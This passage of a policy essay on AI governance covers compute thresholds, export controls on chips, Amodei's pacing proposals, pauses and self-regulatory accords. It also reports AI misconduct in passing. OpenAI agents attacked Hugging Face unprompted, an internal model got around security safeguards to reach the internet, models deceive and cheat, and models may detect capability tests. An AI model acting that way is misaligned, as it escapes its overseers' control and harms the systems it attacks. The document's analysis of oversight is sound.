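Chips also have known speeds, so regulators can estimate a company's training compute fairly well if they know how many chips it used and for how long. They have no comparable way to measure the talent of its researchers. Finally, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes almost all AI chips, depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A rule that these two companies obey therefore affects nearly every buyer of AI chips.

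Sastry and colleagues doubt that rules on the use of AI would be enough without rules on its development. A single copy of a model runs on so few chips that regulators would struggle to find it, especially after a theft or an open-weight release. Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium, another physical input that governments track. Toner's objection applies here too, because the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling.

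### What crossing a threshold requires

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to notify the US government of training runs above 10^26 FLOP and share their safety test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the main thresholds now come from the EU and two US states:

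| Law | Threshold | Who has the heaviest duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developers of all models above it, with some exceptions | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | As in California | January 2027 |

Under the EU law, a model above the threshold counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission disagrees, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Open-weight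 models are not exempt.

The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is low by current standards. Colossus 2 could reach it in about six hours at 40% of its peak speed, and OpenAI used an estimated 94 times as much computation to train GPT-6 Astra. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Commission's evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 40 models pass the threshold, the unit will have less than one person per model.

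California's law mainly requires disclosure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that every developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also publish the results of their risk assessments and a plan for handling catastrophic risks. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

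New York amended its law in March 2026 to match California's more closely. The state's financial regulator will write detailed rules and enforce them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Fines are capped at $1 million per violation, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports. A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at $2 an hour, so one fine would add less than 1% to that cost. Bad publicity probably deters companies more than the fines do. None of the three laws requires developers to ask permission before they train a model.

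### How better methods wear a threshold down

Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given result halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs C₀ today needs

*C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)*

after t months. A tenfold reduction takes 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 would need 10^25 in March 2029 and 10^24 in 2031. The threshold stays the same, but developers can build ever more capable models without reaching it.

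If efficiency improves only 1.6-fold a year, a tenfold reduction in the computing power needed to train a given model takes almost five years. At 16-fold a year, MIRI's median for developers who match an existing model, it takes ten months. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments would have to keep lowering their thresholds, and that developers could eventually train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor.

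A consumer graphics card that averages 6 × 10^13 FLOP per second performs about 2 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. At the eight-month halving rate, it could complete a task that takes 10^26 FLOP today within a year of computing in about ten years' time, or in under three years' time at MIRI's upper estimate of 60-fold a year. The true wait is probably longer, because the card has little memory and, as Gundlach and colleagues found, many of the gains mainly help developers with large clusters.

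In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on many tests even though the computing power used to train it was about a third of the EU threshold. V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Developers can also start from someone else's model. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on its developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of that amount. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, so a company could remove the model's safeguards with 3 × 10^23 FLOP and stay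 far below it.

Regulators have tried to cover distilled models. The EU guidelines count the computing used for the original model as well as for the distillation, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). But a company that secretly distils a rival's model is unlikely to report it. New York's law originally covered models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million (*New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, Mondaq). The final version follows California's definition, which has no such clause.

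Reinforcement learning counts towards the total in both the EU and California, but a FLOP spent on it may add more or less ability than a FLOP of pretraining, so the total is a less accurate measure of what a model can do. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning also needs fewer exchanges between chips. Companies can therefore spread it over several sites more easily, which makes it harder to detect.

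The thresholds count only training compute, so they don't cover capabilities gained through heavy use of inference. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 5% of attempts, and a program can check each one automatically. With 60 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 95%, though the model's training compute hasn't changed. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an example in which repeated attempts and longer reasoning let a model trained with 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise require a model trained with 10^26.

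### A first filter, and what could come after it

The computer scientist Sara Hooker has called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the link between computing power and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this, but reply that a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. Similarly, a tax office may audit every company above a certain turnover without assuming that large companies cheat. Ansari is critical of relying on training compute, but still considers thresholds useful for choosing which models to examine.

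A compute threshold also has practical advantages. Developers know roughly how much computing a training run will take before they start it, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the burden is small if the threshold is high, since only a few companies can do frontier runs, and only once or twice a year.

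The AI Act tells the Commission to update the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, which could counter erosion. However, the version of the law dated July 27, 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 51*, still has the original 10^25. Governments also disagree about whether to raise or lower the threshold. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reports that France and Germany want a higher number to spare their companies. Erosion, by contrast, is a reason to lower it.

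Whether the threshold should rise or fall depends on its purpose. If it should cover only the largest models, it has to rise as they grow. Growth of 4.3-fold a year since 2023 would have raised it from 10^25 to about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. If it should cover every model as capable as those at the 2023 threshold, it has to fall, to about 4 × 10^23 FLOP if the compute needed halves every eight months. These two thresholds differ by a factor of almost 2,000. At $2 per H100-hour, a training run at the lower one would cost around $600,000, so many companies and some universities would have to comply.

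Regulators can also use a model's capabilities or a company's revenue as triggers. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if it is below the computing threshold. This could cover an efficient model like DeepSeek's, but it relies on tests that models may detect, and regulators can use it only after someone has built the model. Revenue is easy to check in a company's accounts, and California's $500 million limit spares small firms the heaviest duties. However, a start-up can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it earns much.

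*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests scoring a model by adding the weighted logarithms of its training and inference compute. If training counts twice as much, a model with a tenth of the training compute gets the same score when it uses a hundred times as much inference. But users choose how much inference to buy after a model is released, so a regulator would have to guess the most that anyone might use.

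### Limiting loss instead of FLOP

When OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki published the company's loss record, he proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is another way to express the pretraining loss L:

*perplexity = e^L*

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, equivalent to a coin toss. GPT-4's loss of about 0.91 gives 2.5.

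A limit on perplexity is attractive because it doesn't weaken when training methods improve. If a new method halves the computing needed to reach a given loss, a company under a FLOP limit can use the savings to build a better model, while a company under a perplexity limit just reaches the same limit with half the computing. A METR employee quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase doubted that perplexity is exactly the right measure but thought it much better than computing alone, since efficiency gains seem to explain much of the recent acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, called perplexity a natural measure to track and limit.

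However, perplexity leaves out everything that happens after pretraining, so a regulator who relied on it would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A binding limit would also give companies a reason to move even more of their computing into reinforcement learning.

Comparisons between companies are also difficult, because the loss per token depends on the tokenizer. A fairly simple solution to this part of the problem is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. For example, a file of 1,200 characters with a total loss of 240 has a loss of 0.20 per character, however many tokens the tokenizer splits it into.

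Differences in training data are harder to correct for. A company that trains on a lot of code will predict code well, while a rival with more legal documents may do better on contracts, so the choice of test text partly determines which company looks more advanced. An outside body could keep a varied, secret collection of texts for testing, but it would need access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz suggests starting with comparisons between models of the same family. These can show when one company speeds up, but a common limit requires measurements that are comparable across companies. Anthropic has said it prefers capability tests, though it published its own loss curve in December.

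### Who may buy or rent the chips

Export controls limit who can get AI chips. In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling China the chips most useful for AI, and restricted the equipment China would need to make its own. It tightened the rules a year later. In January 2025 the Biden administration added a worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declined to enforce.

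In May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever that company is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months before that, though Trump administration officials dispute whether the loophole existed.

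Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, restricts this. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-based companies, and formally withdraws most of the January 2025 system.

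The rule defines "significant" in terms of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 16,000. The limit of 12 million corresponds to about 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, these could do just under 10^25 FLOP in a year, about 1% of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

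A data centre under the limit has too little computing power for a frontier training run but enough for a lot of inference. GLM-5.3 needs about ten H100s, so a data centre could run 75 copies of it without reaching the limit. The chip analysts at SemiAnalysis expect Chinese laboratories to train their models in China and run them abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

### Whether export controls work

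There is good evidence that the controls restrict supply. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Huawei's data centre in Horinger is far less powerful than Colossus 2. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or providers have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. Some of that business may go ahead once companies get licences, so it is too early to judge the rule's lasting effect.

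There is also evidence of large leaks. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That is over one and a half times the capacity of Colossus 2, though the chips are probably spread over many owners and sites. Members of the US Congress are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)).

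Critics have long warned that the controls would push China to build its own chip industry, and that the United States would then lose its influence over supply. By 2024 they could point to an advanced Chinese-made chip in Huawei's phones. Sastry and colleagues note the counterargument that China was working towards independence in chips long before 2022. Both may be true, since a government can spend more on an existing plan when foreign supplies stop.

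Scarcity may also have made Chinese developers more efficient. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers designed their software to work around the slower links. But every developer wants to save computing power, so it is hard to say how much the controls contributed. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with more chips can use them.

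The controls probably slow research into better methods less than they slow large training runs. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated that researchers limited to eight H100s could still have developed about half of them.

In principle, a shortage of chips delays a developer. If the computing power needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing power would be about 27 months behind. At MIRI's rate, a 16-fold fall each year, it would be ten months behind. The best Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by only three to eight months on most measures. Their developers may have more computing power than the controls were meant to allow, or they may catch up faster through distillation and published methods. The lag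 might be even shorter without the controls, but nobody can observe that.

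## Slowing development, limiting access or strengthening defences

Export controls mainly delay developers in a few countries. Other proposals would slow every frontier company, restrict who can obtain dangerous models or make society harder to harm. Each acts on a different part of the readiness inequality. Slower development lengthens the warning before a capability first appears, limits on access lengthen the diffusion lag, and stronger defences shorten the time a society needs to adapt.

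### Amodei's case for a slower pace

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive asked the AI industry to limit how fast capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Under this proposal, which he calls pacing, companies would still train new models, but they would take the time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

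Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The second is that he was alarmed when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, more capable agents with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

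Amodei thought the pause that people called for in 2023 made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of strong models from the weak ones they had. Current models sometimes deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these faults directly. He believes an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen in strict order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic has committed to this on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government support, probably because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast they improve their products. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to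 the extent that anyone can verify it.

On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law based on five principles:

- **Risk assessment.** Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties test the models, and the government can block a release, an internal use or a training run.
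- **Embedded evaluators.** Outsiders work inside every frontier company.
- **A speed limit.** Companies wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before they use a much more capable model to improve future ones.
- **Pacing.** Companies may not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. Its staff can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) links the shorter wait to pressure from investors. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public earlier that month.

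Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. More than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*.

### How much time the waits buy

During a waiting period, research continues with the previous model. If the new model would make research 10% faster, a company that waits 14 days does the work it could have done in 12.7 days with the new model, so it loses about 1.3 days. If the new model would double the speed of research, the company loses seven days. A wait therefore slows development most when the new model is much better than the previous one, which is also when evaluators have the most to test.

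These losses add up over successive models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the total delay:

| Waiting period | Fully automated AI research (Lifland) | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
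| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Both sets of estimates rely on modelling by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, so they are not independent. Lifland, a member of the group, stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. But even the longer wait is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

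Postponing the pretraining run gains even less time. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's researchers keep improving their methods in the meantime, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both may be right, since a company can lose customers by releasing a model late without much changing when AI becomes dangerous. Anthropic is also using the time to protect the model's parameters better, which makes it less likely that a theft will eliminate the diffusion lag.

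The mathematician Olle Häggström compares Amodei's first essay to a driver slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He assumes that once AI improves itself, it might need only six more generations of models to become extremely powerful. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

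A legal waiting period also needs a precise trigger. Suppose the law requires a wait only when a model is 20% better than its predecessor. A company could release ten updates, each 5% better than the last, and end up with a model 63% better without ever waiting. To prevent this, the law would have to compare each model with the last one that went through a wait.

Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. In the growth model from the chapter on AI research, if labour and computing power matter equally, halving the chips for experiments cuts research effort by 29%. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei is open to such a cap but prefers to block models that lack matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making safer technology. Amodei's approach depends on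 evaluators being able to tell whether the safeguards are good enough, and so far they often can't. A cap doesn't require that judgement, but inspectors would have to check that companies don't pass off experiments as work for customers.

### OpenAI's pauses and proposals for a ban

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The pause came after an internal model got around security safeguards to reach the internet, as Lotz (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. These controls probably matter more than the pause, because it lasted only 11 days.

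In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would agree on the limits and need new safeguards before each step up. The proposal resembles Amodei's fifth principle and raises the same question of who judges the safeguards.

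Others want a ban or a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason magazine objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

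### Rivals, China and lost benefits

A company that slows down alone can delay a capability only until the next company reaches it. Suppose one company would have a dangerous capability in June and its closest rival in August. If the first company waits six months, the rival still gets there in August, so society gains only two months of warning.

Amodei's own estimates show how tight this limit is. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are at most a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. One company acting alone could therefore add a few months of warning, and all the American companies acting together could add up to a year. A longer delay would require China's cooperation or a bigger American lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and so would probably require an international agreement.

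Such an agreement looks distant. The United States and China have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. But President Trump has rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (*Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, The Star, 2026). Inspectors would also have to verify that each side was slowing down, and algorithms are much easier to hide than chips.

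Amodei expects a responsible company to influence its rivals to behave more responsibly too, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this method but objects that Anthropic also makes its rivals race faster towards superintelligence.

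The record since September is mixed. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with Elon Musk, backed the first essay within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed. OpenAI announced its own embedded evaluators a month after Anthropic did. But Constantin reports that, a day before Amodei published his second essay, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

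A delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei takes this seriously because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a one-year delay leads to a million deaths because treatments arrive later. Counting only lives, the delay is worthwhile if it takes more than 0.1 percentage points off the chance of a catastrophe that would kill a billion people. Whether people accept that trade will depend on whether they think a year would cut the risk by several points or hardly at all, and nobody can measure the effect well enough to settle the matter.

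### Who sets the rules

Dave Karpf (2026), who studies politics and the internet at George Washington University, believes Amodei is sincere but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. For example, if a law requires every company to run the tests that Anthropic already runs, only its rivals have to change. Karpf points out that the Federal Trade Commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

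The second essay answers part of this criticism, since it calls for binding law and for government power to block models. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with the new rules, and states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas. However, an executive who outlines a law still has a lot of influence over what it leaves out.

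Anthropic had already moved towards binding rules in June, when its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that laws requiring companies only to publish their safety practices were no longer enough. The Decoder reports that Amodei's model for such rules is the US aviation regulator, which inspects aircraft before they enter service.

The federal government has so far chosen self-regulation. On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

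The accord creates no legal duties, so a company that skips an audit pays no fine. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start". The four layers can show whether a company's controls work as intended, but they don't set a level of risk at which the company must stop training.

Embedded evaluators have already started work. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Johnson adds that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture also have evaluators at Anthropic. In November, OpenAI reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential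 information and ask for delays.

Amodei compares AI evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the law puts them there. He expects AI evaluators either to depend on the industry's money for their salaries or to earn a fraction of what the company's staff earn, and eventually to apply for jobs there. METR's critical reviews of Anthropic are some evidence against this, but METR can't stop a training run, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access.

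Congress could change that. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Their main differences, and the legal status of each measure in early December, are as follows:

| Measure | What sets it apart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Companies audit themselves and hire outside auditors | Signed, voluntary |
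| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | A regulator with power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Proposed, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Government approval before release of an advanced model | Proposed, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for models' unintended actions, possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft, not law |
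| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sen. Sanders, Rep. Casar) | Ban on superintelligence and its precursors | Introduced, not law |

Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass will lapse in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' leader in the House, has promised to make AI regulation a top priority for the new majority. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after being signed, so even if Trump signed it in January 2027, those parts wouldn't apply until July 2028, four months after OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

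### Who gets the strongest models first

A company can give defenders early access to a dangerous model, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. This works best when the defenders maintain widely used software. If 200 organisations get a model six months early and use it to fix Linux and the major web browsers, millions of others benefit when they install the patches. But if the 200 are banks that secure only their own systems, nobody else is safer, and attackers may turn to the organisations that were left out.

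Early access also gives its recipients an advantage unrelated to security. A bank can use the same model to write software or analyse markets, and a private company decides which banks get it. The problem is worse if a company shares its best model with no one. According to Axios, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would lengthen the diffusion lag, but the company could still use the models to speed up its research while outsiders saw less of what was coming. OpenAI's essay names competition as a protection against concentrated power, and such secrecy would weaken that protection.

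A government that controls access can also concentrate power, which is one objection to the NSA's reported request to limit cryptography research to a small team.

Open-weight models spread power more widely. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers in any country can examine it. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model for everyone, the way Anthropic had to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June.

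In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that critics of open models should measure marginal risk, meaning the harm an open model makes possible beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. By this standard, publishing a model that is no better than those already available adds little risk. Publishing the first open model that can do something dangerous is riskier, because its developer can't recall it if the risk estimate was wrong.

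Whether to limit access to a model also depends on how fast defenders can use it. A software maintainer with an open-weight model can find and fix flaws within days, so openness helps defenders as well as attackers. A model that helps someone design a pathogen doesn't speed up vaccine trials by nearly as much. Developers could therefore reasonably publish a model that is good at programming but withhold one that is equally good at virology. However, a company can delay the spread of a capability only until a competitor publishes an equivalent model, which took about seven months in the case of Claude Mythos Preview.

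### Preparing for capabilities that spread anyway

Limits on development and access get harder to enforce as more companies can build advanced models, and they block useful work along with harmful work. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends also reducing the harm a capability does, however widely it has spread. It groups such measures by whether they avoid harmful use, defend against it when it happens, or remedy the damage afterwards.

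Fraud with cloned voices shows how such measures combine. Suppose criminals make 1,000 fraudulent calls. Phone companies block half of them, so 500 get through. Banks stop 80% of the resulting transfers by holding large payments until they have called the customer back, which leaves 100 thefts. Investigators then recover half the stolen money. Together, these imperfect measures cut losses by 95%, and they work no matter who built the voice model.

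Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, develop a response and put it into practice, then start again as conditions change. They define resilience as a society's capacity to keep doing this. This requires staff who report incidents, budgets that can change within a year and exercises that reveal what failed.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. If they are right, several extra months of warning will achieve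 little unless hospitals, agencies and courts learn to act faster.

The main objection is that some harms come too fast to adapt to. If one cycle of adaptation takes a year and a threat doubles every four months, the threat is eight times as large by the time the response is ready. A society also has to survive the first harm to learn from it. People can refund a stolen payment and rebuild a hospital's records, but they can't reverse a pandemic's deaths and may not be able to regain control of an AI system that has escaped. Toner's adaptation buffer has the same limit.

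Bernardi and colleagues propose adaptation as a complement to limits on AI. It suits harms that are frequent and survivable, such as fraud and most software attacks, because defenders can learn from each incident. Where a single failure could be irreversible, it makes more sense to delay the capability or restrict access to it, even if that means losing large benefits.

### Where the strategies help and hinder each other

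A delay is most useful to people who already know what to do with it. A 60-day waiting period might add roughly four months, which would let a software maintainer fix a long list of flaws. A waterworks that needs four years to replace its controllers would gain little from those months unless it had already ordered the equipment. Anthropic's June framework therefore combines duties for developers with investment in society's ability to withstand attacks.

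Embedded evaluators can connect the strategies. They may see a dangerous capability months before a company releases the model, but defenders can use that time to prepare only if the evaluators are free to warn them promptly. A company that insists on secrecy, even for good security reasons, may lengthen the diffusion lag without letting defenders know what to prepare for.

Slowing AI development can also slow work on defences. Claude's proofs that software libraries can't crash depend on a strong model, and a general pause would delay better tools of this kind. Anthropic's 14-day wait largely avoids this problem because it exempts safety and security work. However, some exempt work may also make models more capable, such as a better method for training them to resist attacks.

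The sharpest conflict is over China. Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while maintaining export controls, and he supports three bills that would tighten them: the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security Acts. Congress has not yet passed any of the three. A longer American lead would give American companies more room to slow down. But Chinese leaders have little reason to accept a slower pace that preserves that lead, and they may agree only if the United States offers to relax the controls.
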